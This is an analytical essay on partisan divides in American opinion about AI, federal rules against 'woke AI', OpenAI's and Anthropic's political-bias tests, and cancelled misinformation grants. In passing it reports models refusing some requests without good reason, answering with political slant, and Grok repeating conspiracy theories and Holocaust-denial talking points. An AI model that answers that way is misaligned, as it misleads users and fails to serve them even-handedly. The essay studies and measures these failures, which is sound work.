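Two polls from September 2026 found wide partisan gaps in concern about AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A few days later, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

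Polls from earlier in the year had found much less disagreement. In early May, majorities of both parties told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and found a slightly smaller gap between the parties. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue" after finding that the parties saw almost exactly the same level of risk. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans the same question about AI's effect on the country in late winter and again in summer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

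| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 45% | 38% | +7 |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | AI development is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | +5 |
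| University of Wisconsin–Madison, published July | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | +1 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AP-NORC, from Labow, 24–28 September | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | +22 |

The parties may have split over the summer, but the table is weak evidence for it because the two September figures differ from the earlier ones in more than their date.

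The two polls differ partly in which answers they count. Wisconsin's figure combines everyone who called AI somewhat, mostly or very risky. That was about 85% of people, which leaves little room for the parties to differ. YouGov's September figure counts only the most worried answer. Both results can be right if nearly everyone sees some risk and Democrats see more of it, so polls taken in the same week could show either bipartisan concern or a partisan divide.

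The questions about pace are more similar, so they make a better comparison. Democrats stayed between 71% and 77% in all three polls, while Republicans were at 66% to 68% in the spring and 54% in September. Some Republicans may have changed their minds. But AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", which could remind people of competition with China, an issue that matters more to Republicans. AP-NORC also recruits its panel by random sampling, while YouGov lets people sign up.

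Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. In YouGov's early May poll, the three answers about pace add up to 100%, so there was apparently no "not sure" option. Three weeks later they add up to 88%. The share saying "too fast" fell from 71% to 65%, but this is not good evidence that opinion changed, because the options apparently differed. Pew's February survey, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), offered "not sure", and 16% of respondents chose it.

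Pollsters also define the parties differently. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while YouGov reports independents separately. YouGov's Democrats and Republicans are therefore probably more committed than Pew's, and committed supporters tend to disagree more with the other party.

Comparing answers to a question that the same pollster repeats avoids these problems. YouGov has repeatedly asked whether people worry that AI will end humanity, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern had risen among liberals since 2023 and hardly changed among conservatives. Annenberg has the best recent series on general concern.

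### The two Annenberg surveys

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times, so people switching parties should have little effect on the comparison.

| View | Gap, February–March | Gap, June–July |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 45% v 38%: +7 | 41% v 36%: +5 |
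| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% v 53%: +24 | 80% v 58%: +22 |
| Would oppose new data centers in their area | 57% v 39%: +18 | 69% v 54%: +15 |

In each comparison Democrats come first. None of the three gaps grew over those few months. The biggest change was on data centers, where opposition rose by 12 points overall. It rose in both parties, by slightly more among Republicans than among Democrats. This was the only statistically significant change in the full sample.

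The surveys are too small to rule out a modest amount of sorting. Each included around 650 Democrats and 510 Republicans, so chance could shift the gap by up to about ten points, or somewhat less because most people answered twice. The surveys also ended in July, so they cannot show whether the parties split between then and September. They do make a steady, rapid divergence throughout 2026 unlikely.

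Among the same respondents, surveyed in the same weeks, Democrats were only five points more likely than Republicans to expect harm from AI overall, but 22 points more likely to think the government had done too little to regulate it. Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern among state legislators in 2021, who mostly agreed that AI was a concern but disagreed about formal regulation. Even so, 58% of Republicans in Annenberg's summer survey thought the government had done too little, and only 9% thought it had done too much.

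### Which harms divide the parties

Annenberg also asked whether AI's impact would be positive or negative in 13 areas of life, six in the summer survey and seven in the earlier one. Democrats were more negative in all 13. The table shows eight of them.

| Expect a negative impact on | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 58% | 37% | +21 |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | +16 |
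| The economy | 45% | 30% | +15 |
| Accuracy of news online | 57% | 45% | +12 |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | +9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | +9 |
| US competition with China | 47% | 40% | +7 |
| Medical research | 17% | 13% | +4 |

The environment comes first, as the history of climate change would suggest. Data centers' use of electricity and water has made AI an environmental issue, and the parties were already divided over the environment. The gap may have been smaller in 2025, when EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* found that 37% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans thought AI would do the environment more harm than good. But EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, asked a different question, and the comparison has all the problems described above.

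AP-NORC's September poll asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. It too found the parties divided on minimizing environmental harm, and also on competition with other countries. Judging by Pew's figures on American leadership, competition is probably a Republican priority. Similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting American workers and promoting innovation. About eight in ten adults supported the first two.

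The agreement about workers is compatible with the 16-point gap on jobs in Annenberg's survey, because people can expect different amounts of harm and still want the government to prevent it. Goals like protecting workers are also easy to endorse when, as here, nobody has to say whether they would accept slower innovation or higher taxes in return. I suspect many people who want both human control and rapid innovation would disagree about a bill that traded one for the other.

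*Study Report*, a smaller study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, found less division. In October 2025, it asked 403 Americans how much they worried about 16 possible problems with AI, including job losses, misinformation, superintelligence and AI that favours one political side. Answers ranged from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, so the study averaged each person's answers into an overall score. It then tested whether 12 traits predicted that score, including three political ones: how conservative or progressive people were in general, on fiscal matters and on social matters. None of these three predicted overall concern.

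Conservatives were slightly less worried about two individual problems, inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16). Both results remain statistically significant after correcting for the 16 problems tested. They also make sense, since inequality and discrimination were partisan issues long before AI. Worry about politically slanted AI showed no notable relationship with ideology, even though conservatives have complained loudly about it.

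The study is weaker evidence that overall concern is non-partisan. With 403 participants, a correlation much smaller than 0.10 is indistinguishable from zero. Between two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.10 is roughly a ten-point gap on a view that half of people hold, so the study could easily have missed a gap like the five to seven points Annenberg found. The three political traits also overlap heavily, and including them all in one statistical model makes it hard to detect the effect of any one. The result is still evidence against a very large ideological divide in late 2025.

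### The effect of a change of president

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares people's confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively in 2024, under Joe Biden, and in February 2026, under Donald Trump. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Democrats went from 16 points below Republicans to 13 points above them, a swing of 29 points in about a year and a half.

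Much of that swing probably reflects changing trust in the government rather than changing views of AI. Someone who has always believed that AI is dangerous unless the government supervises it well will trust the supervisor less when the other party wins the White House. They will then give a gloomier answer, though their opinion of the technology hasn't changed. In a Pew survey from March 2025, Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to regulate AI (54%) than the United States (36%), while Republicans were more likely to trust the United States (54%) than the European Union (33%).

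Pew's main series does not clearly show partisan sorting over AI. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president, but the gap disappeared after a Republican took office. The simplest explanation is that supporters of the party out of power worry more about a powerful new technology, as they do about much else. The two parties' views of American science also switched between 2023 and late 2025. Pew was not yet asking its AI question during Trump's first term, so the series can't show whether Democrats were more worried then.

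Some of the evidence does not fit this simple account. Pew also asked, without mentioning the government, how confident people were that American companies would develop AI responsibly. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats expressed little or no confidence. By 2026, the figures were 53% and 65%. Voters may have come to associate the companies with the administration. The parties' opinions of AI companies' reputations were also about the same in 2024 but far apart by 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

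Trump may also have changed what some Republicans think of AI itself. He has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", which is a clear elite cue. A supporter who accepts it could become less worried about AI and stay that way under the next president. That would be partisan sorting, unlike relief at having one's own party in charge.

Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen, however. In its 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that it had dropped from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest fall of any political group, though Republicans were still the most trusting. The whole drop occurred under a Republican president who promotes AI.

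A Democratic presidency would help test the two explanations. If Republicans again became the more worried party, the changes since 2023 would look like a reaction to who was in office. If Democrats stayed more worried under their own president, the case for sorting would be much stronger. For now, Republicans are certainly no longer the more worried party, and Democrats probably are, though by how much is uncertain.

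The partisan divide over AI is still mild compared with the one over climate change. AP-NORC's figures on AI are close to Gallup's 2001 figures on whether humans cause global warming, which predate most of the sorting on that issue. This similarity does not predict that opinion on AI will follow the same course. A majority of Republicans still think AI is moving too fast, whereas most no longer blame human activities for warming.

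### Ideology in other countries

International evidence suggests that concern about AI does not naturally appeal to the left more than the right. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was strong in all seven countries, and people on the left were no more supportive than people on the right once the researchers accounted for age, education, perceived risk and other differences.

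The survey also included an experiment in which participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so the researchers could work out how much each feature affected people's choices. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a difference about four times as large as for the other two features. These preferences did not vary with left–right ideology, but they did vary with how risky people thought AI was.

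These results combine the seven countries, and Americans were only 14% of the sample. If the left and right differed by 14 points in the United States and agreed everywhere else, the combined difference would be about two points, which a study could easily miss. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in China and Brazil. So although the survey is good evidence that worry about AI is not consistently tied to one ideology, it does little to show whether American conservatives and liberals agree.

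The gap between Republicans and Democrats in the United States seems to come from American politics. Americans answer a general question about whether AI needs rules on principle. When Annenberg asks whether the government has done too little, they also have to judge the administration in office, and Democrats have an obvious reason to judge a Republican one harshly.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

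That cannot be the only reason Democrats want more regulation, because Democratic officials also wanted more of it while Biden was president. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, and 504 a year later, whether the government should regulate AI.

| AI should be regulated by the government | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
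|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 75% | 43% | +32 |
| 2023 | 84% | 68% | +16 |

ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. In that year, the share of officials who expected AI's overall impact to be negative by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%. The partisan gap on regulation halved, mainly because Republicans changed their minds. On climate change, by contrast, the parties moved apart as the issue became better known.

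As in the polls of voters, Democratic and Republican officials differed more on policy than on expected harms. They had similar views on most of the risks and benefits, but Democrats more strongly supported many policies, including audits of AI used in hiring and rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair.

Most voters do not take their cues from local officials, and 57% of the officials thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Many had little reason to follow a party line, if one existed. Hatz and colleagues finished their second survey in June 2023, before a Republican administration made deregulating AI one of its aims, so the 68% of Republicans who favoured regulation may no longer favour it.

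## Bias: discrimination against groups and political slant in AI models

Democratic local officials were more supportive than Republican ones of auditing the AI used in hiring. Such audits look for algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system treats people worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. When Republican politicians complain about biased AI, they usually mean ideological bias, in which a system's answers favour one political side. Both parties can therefore demand "unbiased AI" but want different tests. A change that reduces one kind of bias can also look like an example of the other.

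### Unequal error rates

Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again if released before trial. The program scores 1,000 people from each of two groups. These invented figures show how the same program can look fair or unfair.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would be rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Would not be rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
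| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 70% | 70% |
| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | 30% | 7.5% |

A harmless defendant in group A is four times as likely as one in group B to be flagged. But the program's maker can reply that a flag means the same thing in both groups, since 70% of flags are correct in each. The program also flags 70% of the defendants in each group who are later arrested.

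The conflict is mathematical. Let *p* be the share of a group who would be rearrested, *s* the share of those people the program flags, and *v* the share of flags that are correct. The share of people who would not be rearrested but are flagged anyway is then *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*). If *s* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, this rate must differ too, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, because police may arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct.

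In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined a tool used in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The tool's maker replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups.

Systems that generate text or images also raise the question of what they should show. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) describes bias as a mismatch between how often something appears in a model's output and how often it occurs in the world. Suppose 20% of a country's engineers are women, but only 5% of the engineers a model draws are. Raising the model's figure to 20% would correct a bias, while raising it to 50% would show the world as some people would like it to be, which the paper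 calls promoting "aspirational imaginaries". Conservative complaints about "woke AI" are largely about this second kind of adjustment.

### From civil rights to "woke AI"

Discrimination was the first of the two meanings of bias to attract political attention. In 2023, Defense One's *AI has a political problem* described a study of American news coverage. The study found that liberal-leaning outlets were more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones, mainly because they worried more that AI would magnify social biases. The protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 affected how both groups covered AI.

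The Biden administration took up the same concern in 2022, when it made protection from algorithmic discrimination one of the five principles in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, told them to assess the impact on fairness of AI that affected people's rights, and to reduce any discrimination they found. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures that officials can follow.

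On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. Three days later, he signed one calling for AI systems free from ideological bias. In April 2025, OMB replaced its 2024 memo on federal agencies' use of AI. The new version kept extra checks on AI that affects civil rights but dropped the separate duty to assess fairness and equity. The wording of some federal research agreements changed in a similar way.

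In July 2025, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the AI that the government buys. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI" and gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. A third said that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

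The order defines DEI to include "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so it treats discrimination as part of the ideology it opposes. The second example would count as discrimination under the older meaning too. But the definition also covers concepts that many people who study algorithmic discrimination rely on, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

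### What the order requires of a vendor

The order covers only federal purchases of large language models. Agencies may buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

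Under that exception, a vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the judgments it has built in, for example by showing the agency its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). It does not normally have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If a vendor breaks the contract and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

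OMB explained how to apply the order in December 2025. In its statement of the neutrality principle, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) forbids favouring "ideological dogmas" but leaves out the order's next words, "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data
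- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Most large developers already publish the first three. If an agency wants more assurance, it can ask how the developer trained the model, what its filters block, and how the model scored on tests for bias. OMB's example of such a test is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". But these requests are optional, so a company can sell a model to the government without testing it for political slant.

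Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It does not cover general standards for testing AI that agencies develop for public use. The guidance therefore does not directly instruct federal testing institutes to study political slant, although other orders might.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for sending users' complaints to the vendor. Most leading developers already had federal contracts, and agencies have to change these only where practicable or before extending them. Hickok's organisation and others complained that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, broke the order by producing conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa and repeating Holocaust denial talking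 points. As of March 2026, the administration was still expanding its use of Grok. The unanswered complaint is a reason to doubt that officials enforce the order neutrally, though one case can't show that they only object to slant in one direction.

### The rules in late 2026

The order is still in force, but agencies are applying it in different ways. The Department of Energy issued its instructions in May 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, spent most of the year revising a standard clause for AI purchases.

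GSA's first draft of the clause, in March, followed the order closely and named DEI as an ideological dogma that AI systems may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected even to the revised clause, and the "unbiased AI principles" were among the complaints, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

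The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity, and must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias. The clause caps the cost of removing a model at 25% of the affected order, but the government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

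The Pentagon has kept closer to the original. On October 20, it sent its purchasing officials template contract language for both principles and told them in a memo that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells to both may therefore face a fairly vague duty in one contract and an explicit neutrality rule in another.

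### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure slant

A simple way to test for ideological bias is to send a model two requests that differ only in their political side and compare the answers. One request might be for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. If the model writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the tester can tell, without deciding which policy is better, that it treated the two sides unequally.

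OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) presents a related test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal question contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded".

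A second AI model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing a political question without good reason. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, but charged questions produced more, especially the liberal ones.

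That last result is hard to interpret because the liberal and conservative questions on a topic are not exact counterparts. The charged liberal questions may have been more provocative than the conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show political bias, but most people aren't asking about politics. If only one answer in 100 were political, almost 1% of the political answers could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

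Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) a month later. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the tested model helped both sides equally well (even-handedness, the main score), acknowledged opposing views and avoided refusals.

| Model | Developer | Even-handedness |
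|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% |

The top four scores are too close to rank. An even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours. Grok's 96% is compatible with the complaints about it, since a model can treat Democrats and Republicans even-handedly and still repeat conspiracy theories.

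Anthropic graded its competitors' models with Claude, which is a conflict of interest, so it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs of answers, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. High agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked, so Llama's low score depends partly on how strictly the grader applies the rules.

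Anthropic also tested the models under different conditions. It gave Claude, Grok and Llama their system prompts but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it had found that system prompts can noticeably change the results. Both companies' tests focus on American politics. Anthropic's covers only single replies, so it would miss a slant that develops over a long conversation.

### What prompted the tests

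The timing suggests political pressure. OpenAI published its test 11 weeks after Trump's order and Anthropic 16 weeks after, and both companies sell to the government. But the December guidance that suggests testing prompt pairs came out after both tests, so officials may have taken the idea from the companies.

Anthropic's work on political slant also began before the order. It has trained its models to be politically even-handed since early 2024, when Biden was president, and has reported paired-prompt results for each new model since February 2025. The reporting began a month after Trump returned to office, so political pressure could have encouraged it. That pressure can't explain why the training started, unless Anthropic was preparing for a possible change of government.

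Users also wanted less slant. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left on contentious topics. More users trusted the models when they gave neutral answers. That gives a company a commercial reason to reduce slant whoever is president. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions months of feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations from across the political spectrum, though some of those organisations presumably had political aims.

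Academics had been reporting left-leaning answers from ChatGPT since 2023. Researchers had often given models the Political Compass, a multiple-choice quiz that OpenAI criticises for covering too little of what people really ask. OpenAI's own test was partly an attempt to improve on such quizzes.

Academic findings and users' complaints are probably enough to explain why the companies were working on political slant. The order probably helps explain why two of them published detailed results within five weeks of each other. Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the companies.

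There is little sign so far that testing for political slant has replaced testing for discrimination. But xAI's disclosures have become less detailed, a change that federal policy did not call for. According to Hickok, the company's published summary for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias, but the summary for Grok 4.1 does not use the word "bias".

### What the public wants

In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate the importance of four features of an AI service from 1 to 7. The features were accuracy, safety from illegal or harmful content, efforts to reduce bias between groups of people, and the promotion of positive social values, or "aspirational imaginaries".

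In the combined data from the two countries, supporters of the Democratic Party and the German Greens rated all four features as more important than other people did, by 0.16 to 0.24 points after accounting for age, gender, education, AI use, views on free speech, and position on a left–right scale. The separate results for each country are rather different.

| Feature | US average | German average | Democrats' difference from other Americans | Greens' difference from other Germans |
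|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.02 | 5.14 | +0.04 | +0.30 |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 | +0.16 | +0.31 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| Promoting social values | 4.55 | 4.43 | +0.26 | +0.32 |

All four German differences are statistically significant, but the only significant American difference is on promoting social values, the practice the "woke AI" order mainly targets. On reducing bias, being a Democrat made almost no difference once the researchers accounted for ideology.

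Americans rated bias reduction 0.11 points lower for each step towards the conservative end of the seven-point ideology scale, so the most liberal and most conservative people would differ by about two thirds of a point. Conservatives in the Clearer Thinking study were also slightly less concerned about discrimination. The gender gap was almost as large as the gap between the ends of the ideology scale, with women rating bias reduction about half a point higher than men.

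These were one-off surveys, so they can't show whether the parties are moving apart. They took place more than a year before the order, and the questionnaire had no questions about political slant. Still, the results suggest that ordinary Americans disagreed much less about reducing unfair treatment than the later fight over procurement would imply.

### Whether slant is an alignment problem

Political slant can be seen as an alignment problem when the developer did not intend it. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want their models to be politically even-handed, but training on internet text and human feedback could still produce a slanted model. Slant is also hard for users to notice because each answer can seem reasonable on its own. Anthropic argues that a model that makes a more persuasive case for one side fails to respect people's independence and their ability to reach their own judgments.

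More than a billion people use AI, so a small political slant in a popular model could affect far more people than a biased newspaper does. A model's owner could also add a slant deliberately and conceal it. A method that detects accidental slant might help to detect deliberate slant too, which ought to interest both parties. However, Hall's study measured whether people notice slant and what they trust, not how much a slanted model changes their opinions.

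The main objection is that nobody agrees on what neutrality is. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no accepted definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. The example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not get a perfect score of zero on OpenAI's own test. Mark Dalton of the free-market R Street Institute made a similar point in the institute's *Tech leader*. Discussing a Pentagon rule on "model objectivity," he asked what objectivity would mean when a model recommends military targets.

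Treating both sides equally can also conflict with telling the truth. Most Democrats blame human activities for global warming, but most Republicans do not. An accurate answer will agree with most Democrats, and a model that made an equally good case for each view would be misleading. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by requiring balance only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints". Somebody still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and the parties often disagree about that. The order has the same difficulty, because it calls systemic racism an ideological concept, whereas many sociologists study it as a question of fact.

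Algorithmic discrimination has no single definition either, as the court example shows, but researchers still do useful work on it by measuring each kind of error separately. They can do the same with slant. For example, they can measure whether a model will joke about one party's politicians but not the other's, and few people would defend a model that did so. This approach works less well for a government contract, where a company can lose business over a term that nobody has defined. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. McSherry worries that officials could use the phrase to reject a company whose model gives answers they dislike.

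## Misinformation and the cancelled research grants

In early 2026, 84% of American adults told YouGov that they were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation. The parties differed widely on some of technology's other effects. Discrimination, for example, worried 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans. YouGov reported no such split on misinformation, and the high overall figure limits how large any split could be. Even if the other 16% all supported the same party, about half of that party would still be concerned. Yet a year earlier, the federal government had cancelled dozens of grants for research on misinformation.

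### Voters and deceptive campaigning

YouGov asked about technology in general, but the parties differ a little more on AI specifically. Annenberg's figures on the accuracy of online news showed this difference, though nearly half of Republicans still expected harm.

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, tested how voters react when a party uses AI to deceive them. In June 2024, during the presidential race, they recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned people to read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, the same conduct by Republican candidates, or nothing. Everyone then rated the parties and answered questions about AI policy.

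Supporters of both parties recognised the deception as a breach of campaign norms, even when their own side was responsible. But they rated their party no lower than the control group did. Opponents and independents didn't lower their ratings of the party responsible either.

Reading about the deception, whichever party was to blame, made Democrats more likely to agree that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately. In the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats agreed. The higher figure for Republicans fits Pew's finding that they were the more worried party in 2023, but it may well be out of date. In a related experiment with 1,985 people that month, support for a halt was 29% in the control group and 38% among people who had read about deceptive uses.

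The participants read short descriptions, and a convincing fake video might have made them angrier. The samples of party supporters also weren't representative. But if voters won't think less of their own party for deceiving them with AI, they seem unlikely to think less of it for cancelling a grant to detect such deception.

### How the research became associated with censorship

During the 2020 election and the pandemic, social media companies removed many posts they considered false or dangerous. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, they also suspended Donald Trump's accounts. Some academics had helped the companies find false claims. The Election Integrity Partnership, led by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington, reported posts about the 2020 election to the companies, which labelled or removed some of them. Many conservatives became convinced that the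 government was using universities and nonprofits as proxies to restrict what people could post (Myers, 2025, *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*).

In 2022, Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts. A federal judge sided with them the following year and restricted officials' contact with the companies. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in June 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue, so it never decided whether the pressure was lawful.

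After Republicans won control of the House, its Judiciary Committee began demanding records in 2023 from universities that studied misinformation. Conservative activists sued some of the researchers. In February 2024, the committee's Republican staff accused the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, of paying for AI tools that would censor speech. Their main target was a programme on trust and authenticity in online communication. Bainbridge (2025) reports in *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation* that NSF cancelled two $5 million projects from that programme on the first day of the 2025 grant terminations.

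Researchers reply that their critics confuse studying false claims with deciding what a company should delete. Myers found no evidence that any of the cancelled studies had led to the censorship of conservatives. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reviewed many of the grants and found none that appeared to fund direct work with a platform to remove content. Some of the work helped platforms remove less content. For example, Community Notes, which lets users of X add context to a post instead of having it taken down, cites several academics with NSF grants.

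Misinformation research had not always been a partisan cause. By Indicator's count, NSF awarded 174 grants that mentioned misinformation or disinformation during Trump's first term and 207 under Biden. NSF had warned in an earlier call for proposals that widespread distortions of the truth "undermine public trust in critical democratic institutions".

NSF began to move away from misinformation research before Trump returned to office. In October 2023, its cybersecurity programme asked for studies of how people create and spread false information online. The December 2024 announcement of the programme's successor did not mention misinformation or manipulation. Bainbridge attributes the change partly to politics. Since the announcement came a month after Trump won the election, officials may have been anticipating the new administration as well as reacting to Congress.

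### The terminations of April and May 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order that accused the previous administration of suppressing speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. In mid-April, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, arrived at NSF. Several people at the agency thought DOGE was behind the grant cancellations that followed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*.

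On April 18, NSF announced in *Updates on Priorities* (2025) that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation if the research "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights of American citizens". This sets a very low bar for refusing funding, because it covers any such study whose results somebody could use to restrict speech, even if the study itself restricts none.

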